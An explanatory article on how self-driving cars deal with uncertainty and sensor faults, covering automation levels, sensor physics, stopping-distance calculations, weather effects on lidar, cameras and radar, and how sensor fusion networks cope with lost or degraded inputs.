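# How self-driving cars cope with sensor failure and uncertainty

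## How a self-driving car works and where uncertainty enters

A self-driving car has a computer that steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches of a trip, using sensors to work out what is around the car. Engineers have built experimental versions for decades, but paid rides with nobody at the wheel are recent. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and reports more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

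The computer works from measurements of the road, which are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Rain may cover a lens, a mattress may lie in the lane, or another driver may turn without signalling. The car still has to choose a speed and a path many times a second, so its safety depends heavily on how it drives when its information about the road is poor.

### Who takes over

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual source of vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A person remains the driver, watches the road and must be ready to take over at any moment, even if the car does all the steering and braking. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car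 to a safe stop without human help, but it works only under limited conditions. A Level 5 system works without those limits.

The levels describe roles that people do not always fill. For example, SAE International still considers someone the driver if they stop watching the road while using adaptive cruise control. A Level 2 label therefore identifies who is supposed to catch a failure, but does not guarantee that anyone will.

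It has become harder for a passenger to tell a car that needs a supervising driver from one that doesn't. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a class of product that the industry calls "L2++", with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as the main example. The car can drive the entire trip to a chosen destination while the driver monitors it and stays ready to intervene instantly. Tesla's customers remain legally responsible for the vehicle (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo's robotaxis carry no driver, and Tesla has put a few driverless Cybercabs into paid service in Austin, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*. If the cameras fail in a supervised Tesla, the designers can rely on the driver to take over, but a driverless car has to handle the failure itself because nobody on board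 can.

Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which it is designed to drive. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Waymo launched in Austin in March 2025 within a fixed area, which it widened as it gathered driving data. A change in the weather can put a car outside its domain even if it stays on the same street.

### What the sensors measure

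Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h along a two-lane city street on a wet evening. A pale lump the size of a football lies in its lane 60 metres ahead, a little over four seconds away. Beyond the lump, an oncoming car is slowing as it nears a junction, where it may turn left across the self-driving car's path.

A camera measures the light that falls on each pixel, and software uses this to identify colour, texture, lettering and brake lights. A single image doesn't record distance, because a small object nearby and a larger one farther away can fill the same pixels. Software has to infer distance from cues such as apparent size, and *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that in unfamiliar conditions the software may produce a confident but wrong answer.

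Lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes. If τ is the round-trip time and c the speed of light, the range is R = cτ/2, so the echo from a lump 60 metres away comes back after 0.4 millionths of a second. Lidar measures the lump's position and outline precisely, but it cannot read a sign or reliably tell a crumpled bag from a stone of the same size, because their outlines are much the same.

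Radar sends out radio waves and directly measures an object's speed towards or away from the car from the change in the echo's frequency. Radio waves also get through rain and fog that block a camera's view, but radar distinguishes directions only coarsely, so it may blur an object into whatever is beside it. Waymo combines radar with cameras and lidar, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. Bad weather, dirt and glare degrade each kind of sensor differently.

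The survey starts from the point that a car infers nearly everything it needs for a driving decision from light, echo times and frequency shifts. None of these instruments directly measures whether an object is a bag, whether the road is free or whether a road user is about to turn.

### From measurement to braking

The driving pipeline turns those measurements into movement. The first stage, perception, matches lidar points to camera pixels and produces a list of objects with their positions, speeds and types. It also estimates the car's own position, using satellite positioning, motion sensors and often a detailed map as well as lidar and camera data. In the example, perception might list a stationary object at 60 metres, probably a bag, and a car at 90 metres that is slowing.

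Such a position is an estimate, and its standard deviation measures how widely repeated estimates spread around their average. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of estimates fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

Prediction then forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds, including whether an oncoming car will go straight or turn. Planning picks a path and speed for the self-driving car, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle then repeats with new measurements.

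A small error at the start of this chain can lead to an unsafe manoeuvre even when every later step processes its input correctly. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes a hypothetical case in which the camera has shifted by one degree relative to the lidar, which produces a sideways error of 1.75 metres at a distance of 100 metres. Perception matches a pedestrian in the image with the wrong lidar points and, because the match looks consistent, reports the position with a small standard deviation. Prediction uses that standard deviation and forecasts too narrow a range of movements. The planner calculates an acceptable collision risk from the forecast and drives into a gap that is too small.

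### Broken parts and parts that cannot cope

The slipped camera is a fault, meaning that something no longer meets its specification. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers faults such as a broken cable or a failed chip. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies, where everything works as built but the system still cannot handle the situation.

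Many traffic lights, for example, use LEDs that flicker faster than the eye can follow, and a camera with a short exposure can catch the lamp in its off phase. Although the lamp, camera and software are all working, the survey notes that without special circuitry a perception network can then systematically miss a lit signal.

Faults and insufficiencies need different remedies. Engineers can often find a fault by comparing how a part behaves with how it behaves when it works properly, and a spare of the same type may be able to take over. A spare camera of the same type gives much less protection against an insufficiency, because if one camera can't handle a scene, the other probably can't either.

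In the street scene, uncertainty has three sources. The sensors may be degraded, for example by a film of water that smears the lump into a pale patch. The object may be unexpected because the perception network's training data included few things like it. The oncoming driver may behave erratically, braking for the junction and then carrying on, or turning without signalling. Better hardware helps most with the water and least with the driver, because the driver may not have decided what to do yet.

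### Why the best guess is not enough

Suppose the detector gives a lump on the road a 60% chance of being a plastic bag and a 40% chance of being a rock. If the perception system passes on only its best guess, the planner receives "bag" and the car drives on.

We can assign each outcome a loss, which measures how bad it is in arbitrary units. Hitting a rock has a loss of 1,000. Braking has a loss of 10 whatever the lump is, because of the delay and the small risk from traffic behind. Driving over a bag has a loss of 0. To get an action's expected loss, we multiply the loss of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results.

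| Action | If it is a bag (60%) | If it is a rock (40%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Brake | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a detector gives an object in the road a 40% chance of being a rock and a 60% chance of being a bag. If the planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 to hitting a rock, 10 to braking and none to hitting a bag, the expected penalty for driving on is 400, so the car should brake even though the object is probably a bag. Braking has the lower expected penalty whenever the probability of a rock exceeds 10/1,000, or 1%, so the car should brake even if the detector is 98% sure the object is a bag. If a lorry is following closely and the penalty for braking rises to 100, the threshold rises to 10%. The planner therefore needs the probability of a rock, which the label "bag" alone does not provide.

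The detector's probabilities also have to be accurate. If it reports a 0.5% chance of rock for a kind of object that turns out to be a rock 5% of the time, the planner computes an expected cost of 5 and drives on, when the true figure is 50. Probabilities are called calibrated when they match how often things turn out true, and without calibration the planner's expected costs are unreliable. Overestimating the risk is also a problem, because a detector that assigns a 2% chance of rock to every harmless bag makes the car brake repeatedly for litter.

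*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, published in 2017 by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, is a well-known early argument for passing probabilities down the pipeline instead of hard decisions. Each component should take in the uncertainty of the one before it and pass on its own, so that the planner can weigh the consequences of a plausible mistake upstream. In the paper's example, the perception system misses an oncoming car's flashing indicator at a junction and also fails to detect that the car is in the turning lane. The prediction system has no basis for predicting a turn if it receives only hard labels, but when probabilities are passed on, the planner still receives some chance of a turn and the self-driving car avoids the crash.

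In one account of the first death in a car with an assisted driving system, the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. The account describes no broken component, so the crash falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

Roboticists had tracked uncertainty for decades, but by 2017 deep learning had taken over perception, and most of those networks output labels with no measure of uncertainty. McAllister and colleagues offered a research agenda and a thought experiment, but no road test. They knew of no work that fed perception's uncertainty into prediction, and they expected doing so in real time to be extremely difficult. They also recognized that avoiding collisions cannot be the only goal, because a car could best achieve it by never moving.

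### One network in place of many modules

The 2017 pipeline consisted of separate modules with hand-written interfaces. Much of that design is gone. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the turning point to Tesla's version 12 in 2024, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network that turns camera input into vehicle controls. Wayve and Waabi are also building such "end-to-end" systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

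Waymo has moved in the same direction without adopting a single network. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Waymo model with three large parts. One fuses the sensor data quickly, a second interprets unusual scenes using a vision-language model, and the third predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Waymo trains the parts together, using errors in the final output to adjust all three, but the model still produces a readable list of objects and road features. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Nvidia keeps even more of the old structure. At an industry summit in September 2026, covered in Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), it presented a design in which a classical system and a reasoning network each propose a path and an arbitration layer selects one.

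The term "end-to-end" thus doesn't reliably indicate how a car's driving software is structured. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, uses it for a way of training that is compatible with keeping modules. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise finds that these systems keep a good deal of learned structure.

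For uncertainty, joint training cuts both ways. A hand-written record of an object might hold its type, speed and turn signal, and whatever does not fit the form is lost. A learned interface passes a long list of numbers whose meaning the network works out in training, and those numbers can carry a hint that the bag has a suspiciously hard edge. This could remove the bottleneck that troubled McAllister and colleagues, who favoured joint training themselves. (One of them, Alex Kendall, now runs Wayve.)

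But joint training alone does not force those numbers to contain a calibrated probability of "rock", and an engineer cannot simply read one from them. *SUPER-AD* (2025), which proposes a planner that takes perception's uncertainty as an input, asserts that end-to-end planners otherwise have no mechanism to recognise it. That seems too strong, since a network may learn to slow down for blurry scenes without being designed to. Still, it is hard to dispute that nobody can check the uncertainty if it has no explicit form. The 2017 paper proposed training the whole system jointly while still requiring readable outputs at each stage, which is close to what Waymo now describes.

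It is still unclear which design is safer. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that end-to-end networks had begun to outperform modular systems by 2024–2025. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety requirements. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo because of its head start.

### When each action changes the next input

Errors that pass from the sensors to the car's controls also affect later sensor readings. A wrong steering command moves the car, so the sensors record the street from a slightly wrong position, and the next estimate starts from there. A network trained on competent human driving has seen few images taken from halfway out of a lane, so its estimates may get worse as the car drifts.

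Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, put this loop into equations. They distinguish random noise, a steady bias, and sudden switches between modes of perception, such as when a sensor fails or a lorry blocks the view. A one-dimensional version shows the idea. Let e be the car's distance from where it should be, and let each cycle turn it into

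e(next) = a·e + b

where b is the push from a biased measurement and a is the share of the old error that survives the correction. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 metres, the error settles at 1 metre, ten times the bias. With a = 1.1 and no bias at all, an error of 10 centimetres grows to 1.7 metres in 30 cycles, or three seconds at ten cycles a second.

Switching between modes makes a vary. If each cycle's mode is independent of the last, the condition that Yan and colleagues derive for keeping the average squared error bounded reduces to requiring that the average of a² stay below 1. Suppose a is 0.9 in normal cycles and 1.5 in bad ones. If one cycle in ten is bad, the average of a² is 0.95 and the car recovers. If one in five is bad, it is 1.10 and the average squared error grows without limit, even though perception works normally 80% of the time. Their model greatly simplifies the surrounding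 traffic, and they tested it only on car-following in simulation. It still shows that a perception system's average accuracy is not enough to determine whether the car will hold its course, which also depends on how often bad cycles occur and how the controller responds to them.

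## Working out how far the car must see, and what weather and faults take away

A controller can correct for an obstacle only if perception reports it while there is still room to stop. The room it needs is the stopping distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay between the obstacle coming within range and the brakes taking hold, and a is the deceleration. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a delay of half a second, the car travels 10 metres before it begins to slow. Braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road takes another 29 metres, for a total of about 39 metres. On snow the car may slow at only 2 m/s², which raises the total to 110 metres.

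A car's deceleration cannot exceed μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for adapting a car's safety margins to the weather, sets μ to 0.8 for a dry road, 0.4 for a wet one and 0.2 for snow, which gives limits of about 7.8, 3.9 and 2.0 m/s². These are simulator settings. Grip on real snow varies with temperature, packing and tyres, so a designer has to measure it or assume the worst.

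Rearranging the formula gives the highest speed from which the car can stop within a distance R:

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aR)

The table applies this with the same half-second delay. R is the distance at which the car reliably detects an obstacle, which is usually much less than the maximum range on a sensor's data sheet.

| Distance R | Dry road (7 m/s²) | Wet road (3.9 m/s²) | Snow (2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
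| 110 m | 35.9 m/s | 27.4 m/s | 20.0 m/s |
| 60 m | 25.7 m/s | 19.8 m/s | 14.5 m/s |
| 30 m | 17.3 m/s | 13.5 m/s | 10.0 m/s |

Snow increases the distance the car needs to stop and reduces its sensor range, R. If snow cuts R from 110 to 60 metres, the highest safe speed drops from 35.9 m/s on the dry road to 14.5 m/s (52 km/h). That speed would be 20 m/s if snow reduced only grip, and 25.7 m/s if it reduced only range.

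In the street scene, the car is travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road with a pale lump 60 metres ahead. It needs about 32 metres to stop, so it has two seconds to identify the lump before it has to brake. On snow it would need 55 metres, which would leave about a third of a second.

The formula assumes that the obstacle stands still and the road is straight. If an oncoming car has drifted into the lane, the stopping distances of both cars have to fit into the gap. In a bend, steering and braking share the same grip, so the combined acceleration √(a_x² + a_y²) cannot exceed μg, where a_x is the braking acceleration and a_y the cornering acceleration. On snow, a car that takes a bend with a radius of 80 metres at 10 m/s uses 1.25 m/s² for cornering. That leaves about 1.6 of its 2 m/s² for braking at first, and more as the car slows.

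Yang and colleagues tested what happens when a car misjudges the road's grip. In their simulator, a car followed another that braked hard to a stop. On snow, a controller that kept assuming dry-road grip succeeded in half of its runs. When it failed, it typically braked and steered harder than the surface allowed and slid out of the lane. A controller that recognised snow in the camera image and lowered its assumed grip succeeded every time. Its image classifier had been trained on snow from the same simulator, so the result is better evidence that knowing the grip matters than that a camera can judge it on a real road.

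### Lidar in fog and snow

Fog droplets scatter laser light out of the beam on the way to the target and again on the way back. This reduces the echo from a target at distance R to exp(−2αR) of its clear-air strength, where α measures how strongly each metre of fog weakens the light. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses this law to add fog to simulated driving scenes. It defines visibility as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, which is about 3/α. With α at 0.03 per metre, visibility is 100 metres, and the echo falls to 5% of its clear-air strength for a target at 50 metres and 0.25% for one at 100 metres.

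The same visibility figure may refer to different fog densities in different papers. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) defines visibility by a 2% contrast threshold. At that threshold, 100 metres of visibility means a denser fog than it would at a higher one, and the target at 50 metres returns 2% of its clear-air echo.

The range lost to fog depends on the target. Even in clear air, the echo from a surface wider than the beam weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose a lidar can just detect a pale van at 200 metres in clear air and a person in a dark coat at 100 metres. In fog with α at 0.03, the combined loss from distance and fog cuts those ranges to about 48 and 35 metres. By the stopping formula, a car that must be able to stop for the person on a wet road can then travel at no more than about 14.7 m/s.

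Fog also sends some light straight back to the sensor. When this echo is stronger than the target's, Panwar and colleagues' simulation replaces the target's point with a nearer one in the fog, so the lidar misses a real object and reports a false one. Similarly, a snowflake a few metres from the car reflects part of a pulse, which produces a point in empty air and weakens or blocks the echo from whatever is behind it. Filters can remove isolated, dim points, but a strict filter may also delete the few points that a distant pedestrian returns.

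Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, measured how real snowfall affects five lidar detectors. One of their two datasets comes from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, where falling snow made up between 0.7% and 28% of the points in a scan. The other is the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), recorded around Waterloo, Ontario. When Yang and Bos sorted the scans by the number of snow points, they found that detection of cars improved in both datasets as the snow thickened, although they had expected it to get worse.

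Filtering out the snow points raised detection scores in the Michigan data by 6.7% on average, so falling snow did impair detection, but the upward trend remained. Cars in heavier snowfall also returned more points, and the number of points on a car predicted detection far better than the snowfall did. Yang and Bos suspect that the extra points come from snow lying on the cars. It adds bulk and scatters light in all directions, whereas smooth paint can deflect a slanting pulse away from the sensor.

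This doesn't show that lidar works better in snow than in clear weather, because the study compared lighter with heavier snowfall and had no clear-weather scans of the same streets. It also covered only cars. Pedestrians offer a much smaller surface, and Yang and Bos leave open whether settled snow would help lidar detect them. They also cite an earlier study which found that heavy snow reduced vehicle detection by up to 50%, although that study pooled four datasets recorded with different lidars.

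Some of the loss in snow may come from how the detector was trained. In the Canadian data, filtering out the snow points made almost no difference. Yang and Bos say this fits an earlier argument that detectors can learn to tell the effects of weather from real objects. A detector that does badly in snow may therefore be receiving usable echoes that it has not learned to interpret. In *ReaLiTy and LADS*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) turn clear lidar scans into snowy or rainy ones, so developers can train a detector on bad weather without waiting for snow or rain.

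### Cameras in rain, glare and darkness

In fog, a camera loses contrast. *FogDrive* describes the brightness of each pixel as

I = J·T + A·(1 − T), with T = exp(−βx)

where J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, x is the distance to the object and β plays the same role as α for lidar. As x grows, T shrinks and everything drifts towards the same grey. With β at 0.03, a dark tyre and the road beside it keep 22% of their contrast at 50 metres. The lidar echo from there falls to 5% because the laser light crosses the fog twice. That does not make the camera the better sensor in fog, since a lidar receiver can pick out a very weak pulse, while a network has to recognise a whole shape from faint differences.

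A water drop on the lens is too close to be in focus, and it bends light from the scene into a smear. It also covers the same pixels in frame after frame, so a cyclist who stays behind that patch can remain hidden for seconds. Mud or an insect blocks the patch completely, and condensation blurs the whole image. Glare drives pixels to their maximum value, so they record the same white whether or not a pedestrian is in front of the sun. Possenti and colleagues catalogue all of these effects but do not measure how many objects each one causes a detector to miss.

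A clean, well-exposed image can still lack what the car needs. *SnowyLane* (2025) is a set of simulated images of rural roads with three snow settings. In the heaviest, snow hides both the lane markings and the asphalt. A better camera cannot recover lines that are under the snow, so the project studies whether roadside posts can show where the lane runs.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* is one of the more detailed recent comparisons of detection losses on real roads. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on about 12,400 images from clear days, then tested them, with no further training, on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. A detector's score rises when it finds labelled objects and falls when it makes false detections. The table shows how much of their clear-day score the detectors lost, as a range across all five.

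| Object | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0–11% | 6–15% | 0–0.5% | 22–34% |
| Person | 9–13% | 21–27% | 1–11% | 35–49% |
| Truck | 0–12% | 2–39% | 24–40% | 73–91% |
| Bus | 0% | 51–68% | 45–66% | 77–88% |
| Average of the four | 0–3% | 19–35% | 16–24% | 50–63% |

Darkness reduced detection more than any weather did. The detector with the best clear-day score found 55% of the labelled people on clear days, 42% in rain and 36% at night. Many of those people were probably small and far away, but the stopping calculation requires the car to detect distant people early.

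The fog results are suspect because every detector scored at least as well on buses in fog as on clear days, and fog can hardly make a bus easier to recognise. Mahin and colleagues took their clear and bad-weather images from two different collections, so the streets, cameras and distances may have changed along with the weather. The fog images also contained only 23 buses, and the night images only 22 trucks, so the scores for those are uncertain. The losses in rain and at night are large enough that I would not expect these problems to account for them entirely, but I would not use the exact percentages in a design calculation.

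These detectors had also never been trained on bad weather, so the losses include the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. Detectors trained on rainy and dark streets should lose less.

### Why radar gets through, and what it gives up

Car radar works at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets measure between 1 and 40 thousandths of a millimetre, much less than the radar wavelength, so fog barely scatters radar waves. Lidar wavelengths are around a thousandth of a millimetre, close to the size of the droplets, so fog scatters lidar light strongly. Raindrops are much bigger and do weaken radar, more so in heavier rain. Still, *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) draws on studies that report negligible effects on radar in fog and rain, but moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras.

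Because radar has a long wavelength, an antenna small enough for a car cannot focus it into a narrow beam. Boreas, a public collection of driving recordings, includes data from a rotating radar with an angular resolution of 0.9 degrees and a lidar with a resolution of 0.2 degrees. At 100 metres, those angles span 1.6 metres and 35 centimetres, so radar blurs together neighbouring objects that lidar can often separate.

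Radar also produces ghost targets. A pulse that bounces off a crash barrier before reaching a lorry travels further than the direct one, so the radar may report a second lorry where there is none. Braking for a ghost endangers the traffic behind, but software that filters out echoes too readily will sometimes remove a real vehicle.

Weather can also impair radar, which sits behind a plastic cover called a radome. Water, mud or ice on the cover weakens the signal before it reaches the road. A radar that works well in falling snow can therefore fail when slush builds up on the bumper.

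Detectors that use lidar scored higher in normal weather than *RADE-Net* (2026), a radar-only detector, but their scores fell drastically in fog, rain, sleet and snow, and *RADE-Net* overtook them in almost all of those conditions. The radar detectors scored notably better in bad weather than in good, which the paper attributes to differences in how far away the labelled objects were in each kind of weather. The rise doesn't mean that bad weather improves radar, because scores sorted by weather also reflect what was on the road that day, as with the snow-covered cars in Michigan.

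### Artificial weather and real weather

Researchers can avoid that problem by adding artificial weather to a clear recording, so that nothing else changes. In 2023, Dong and colleagues introduced nuScenes-C, an influential benchmark that adds 27 kinds of synthetic corruption to driving data, covering weather, sensor noise and misalignment. *FogDrive* takes the same approach with a simulator. It contains 666 scenes, each in clear air and in three densities of fog, with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. If a detector finds a car in the clear version but misses it in the foggy one, the fog must be the cause.

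Synthetic weather is limited to the effects that somebody modelled. According to Yang and Bos, simulations of snow for lidar mostly add flakes in the air and leave out the snow that settles on cars and roads. These simulations typically show detection getting steadily worse as snowfall increases, but Yang and Bos found the opposite in real recordings.

CARLA, the simulator behind *FogDrive* and much other research, applies weather mainly to the camera images. Its lidar pulses travel in straight lines without scattering, so *FogDrive* and *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* both add lidar fog from a separate model. Both leave the radar data unchanged, on the grounds that fog barely affects radar and that an invented effect would mislead. This is reasonable for fog in the air, but it leaves out slush on the radome. It also means that any benefit from adding radar in these tests comes partly from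 leaving weather effects out of the radar data.

Real bad weather also changes many things at once. A snowstorm darkens the sky, hides the lane markings, coats the lenses and reduces grip. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several parts that were supposed to be independent. A test that adds one corruption at a time will not reveal such failures.

Real recordings of these combinations exist but are scarce. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset*, one of the standard sources for snow, covers just over 20 kilometres of driving on three days. Synthetic weather is better for comparing two detectors in a known density of fog. But an engineer who wants to know how much range a particular car loses on a January evening needs recordings from that car on several such evenings.

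### Faults that weather tests leave out

Sensors also degrade on clear days. Possenti and colleagues reviewed research on camera, lidar and radar problems and sorted them into five categories by cause. They then released software with 94 routines that add these problems to recorded sensor data, a technique called fault injection. The examples below come from their catalogue, and the numbers show how many routines cover each sensor.

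| Category | Example | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | An ageing laser loses power, which shortens a lidar's range | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | Mud on a protective window creates a blind spot | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | A radar points slightly away from its intended direction | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | A driver program crashes and the sensor stops sending data | 6 | 4 | 6 |
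| Synergistic | A cracked lens lets in moisture, and the condensation scatters light | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 41 | 27 | 26 |

Possenti and colleagues use "fault" broadly enough to include mud and fog, which fall under ISO 21448. Hardware, calibration and software problems belong mainly to ISO 26262. Synergistic problems, which combine causes from other categories, can fall under both.

Software faults can increase the distance a car needs to stop, even when its images are undamaged. The toolkit's timing routine delivers camera and lidar frames up to 0.8 seconds late. At 20 m/s the car travels 16 metres in that time, which increases the distance it needs on a dry road from 39 to 55 metres. The toolkit simulates a camera crash by repeating the last good frame, so the planner may receive a sharp image of a clear road after an obstacle has appeared.

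Calibration faults are hard to notice for a similar reason. Each sensor appears healthy on its own, and the error shows up only when software compares the positions they report for the same object. The slipped camera described earlier is an example. Vibration and ageing can cause the same error so gradually that the system never obviously breaks.

Researchers have studied faults far less than weather. Possenti and colleagues find that public datasets of difficult driving concentrate on weather, with few examples of hardware, calibration, software or compound faults. There is especially little research on radar faults, and one of the main studies they cite on radar hardware failure models a radar on an aircraft. Earlier work on compound faults mostly covers a few combinations, such as simultaneous noise in the camera and lidar.

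The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues makes such faults easier to study but does not yet supply the missing measurements. They illustrate it on one frame per sensor and report no detection scores. They also chose most of the severity levels by judgement, without calibrating them against damaged sensors, so a detector that handles "severe" mud in the toolkit may still fail on a muddy road. The numbers of routines also do not indicate how often each fault occurs in traffic.

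The earlier lidar example shows why combinations of faults and weather deserve more attention. In fog with α at 0.03, the lidar could detect the person in the dark coat at 35 metres, and a car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road needs 32 metres to stop. If the laser has lost half its power with age, it still detects the person at 71 metres in clear air. That is more than twice the distance the car needs, so the wear may go unnoticed for months. In the fog, however, the range drops to 29 metres, and the car can no longer stop in time.

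## Combining sensors so that the car can lose one

Fog would barely shorten the range of a radar mounted beside the worn lidar, so a car with both might still detect the person in time. Sensor fusion, which combines the readings of several sensors, can make up for a weak sensor, but only if the car relies less on that sensor as its readings get worse.

### Weighting readings by their accuracy

Suppose a lidar measures the distance to a stopped vehicle as 50 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. A radar measures 52 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the two errors are independent and neither sensor is biased, the most accurate weighted average gives each reading a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation and σ² is its variance:

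x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The variance of the result is 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). The lidar reading gets a weight of 25 and the radar reading a weight of 1, so the combined estimate is 50.1 metres, give or take 0.2. The Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking objects, uses the same rule in every cycle to combine a new measurement with the position predicted from the previous cycle.

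If snow raises the lidar's true standard deviation to 3 metres, its weight should fall from 25 to 1/9, which moves the estimate to 51.8 metres, give or take 0.95. The table compares this result with those of a system that keeps the old weights and one that ignores the lidar.

| Method | Estimate | Standard deviation the car computes | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, correct weights | 50.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
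| Snow, correct weights | 51.8 m | 0.95 m | 0.95 m |
| Snow, old weights | 50.1 m | 0.2 m | 2.9 m |
| Snow, radar alone | 52.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |

If the vehicle is really at 52 metres, the estimate made with the old weights is wrong by nearly 2 metres. That is almost ten times the standard deviation the system computes, so a planner that leaves a margin of two standard deviations allows only 40 centimetres for the error. In this example the lidar reads too near, so the car only brakes early. If the lidar had read too far, the car would have nearly 2 metres less room than planned.

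With the old weights, the combined estimate is also about three times less accurate than the radar alone. A spare sensor can therefore make the car's estimate worse if nothing updates the weights. The formula can't update them because the standard deviations are inputs to it.

### Why a trained network can collapse without one input

Most current perception networks combine camera and lidar data before using either to estimate how far away an object is. They convert images and lidar points into grids of numbers called features and merge these, often on a map of the scene viewed from above. This lets the network detect a cyclist by combining a faint outline in the image with only three lidar points. But the network learns how to merge the features during training, usually from recordings in which every sensor worked.

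In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025), Park, Kim and colleagues tested object detectors after deleting all the data from one type of sensor. They used nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from a car with six cameras and a lidar. The scores below run from 0 to 100. They rise when a detector places the right kind of object close to its true position, and fall when it reports objects that aren't there.

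| Detector | Cameras and lidar | Lidar data deleted | Camera data deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (uses cameras only) | 34.9 | 34.9 | 0 |
| CenterPoint (uses lidar only) | 56.2 | 0 | 56.2 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0 | 61.6 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0 | 59.7 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |

TransFusion and SparseFusion score zero without lidar, even though all six cameras still work, while a detector trained without lidar scores 34.9. The two networks' training included nothing like an empty lidar map, so their later layers receive a combination of features they never learned to interpret. If a network uses lidar to propose where objects might be, losing lidar also leaves it with no locations to look up in the images.

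Losing the cameras lowers the score much less, but the score is based on finding objects in the right place, which is what lidar does best, and not on whether the car can still recognize a red light.

One remedy is to hide a sensor's data at random during training so that the network learns to work without it. CMT is trained this way and keeps more than half of its score when the lidar data is missing, and it loses little or nothing when both sensors work.

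Park and colleagues' own detector, MoME, keeps the sensors more separate. It has three decoders, or "experts": one uses camera features, one uses lidar features and one uses both. For each possible object, a small network called a router examines the features around its location and picks an expert. Park and colleagues first trained the experts on complete data, then froze the experts and trained the router. During the router's training, they deleted the camera data a third of the time and the lidar data another third, so the right expert was always known. The router adds 4 milliseconds to a processing time of 270.

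The router matters because the experts' confidence scores are not comparable. When Park and colleagues removed it and used the most confident expert's answer, the score with both sensors working fell from about 70 to 33. Choosing by confidence can favor an overconfident expert whose answer is worse, which is the same fault as keeping the old lidar weights in snow.

MoME helps most when part of the data is missing. If the lidar covers only the 120 degrees ahead, MoME scores 50.6 and CMT 43.9. But the router hardly changes its choices in bad weather or at night, when one sensor may be much worse than the other. It sends 94% of possible objects to the expert that uses both sensors when both work well, and 99% in fog, in rain and at night. MoME still scores 1.6 points more than CMT in simulated fog, but the router can't account for much of that gain. It learned from complete sensor failures,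 and there is only weak evidence that it handles degradation by weather.

### Weighting by predicted damage

Mud may ruin one corner of an image and leave the rest useful, so the weights should also vary within a sensor's data. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) proposes a reliability score for each sensor. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability separately for every cell of the image and of the lidar map.

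Their system, VG-SAF, learns from artificial damage. Software applies eight kinds of camera fault and five kinds of lidar fault to clean simulated data, such as mud on the lens or a blocked wedge of the lidar's view. Because the software creates the damage, it can label each cell with a severity M, from 0 for untouched to 1 for destroyed. The network then compares clean and damaged versions of the same scene and learns to predict a number V for each cell, with the target

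V = V(clean) · exp(αM)

For most outputs, α is 3, so V should be about 20 times higher in a destroyed cell than in a clean one. For the lidar object detector, α is 4.6, so V should be about 100 times higher.

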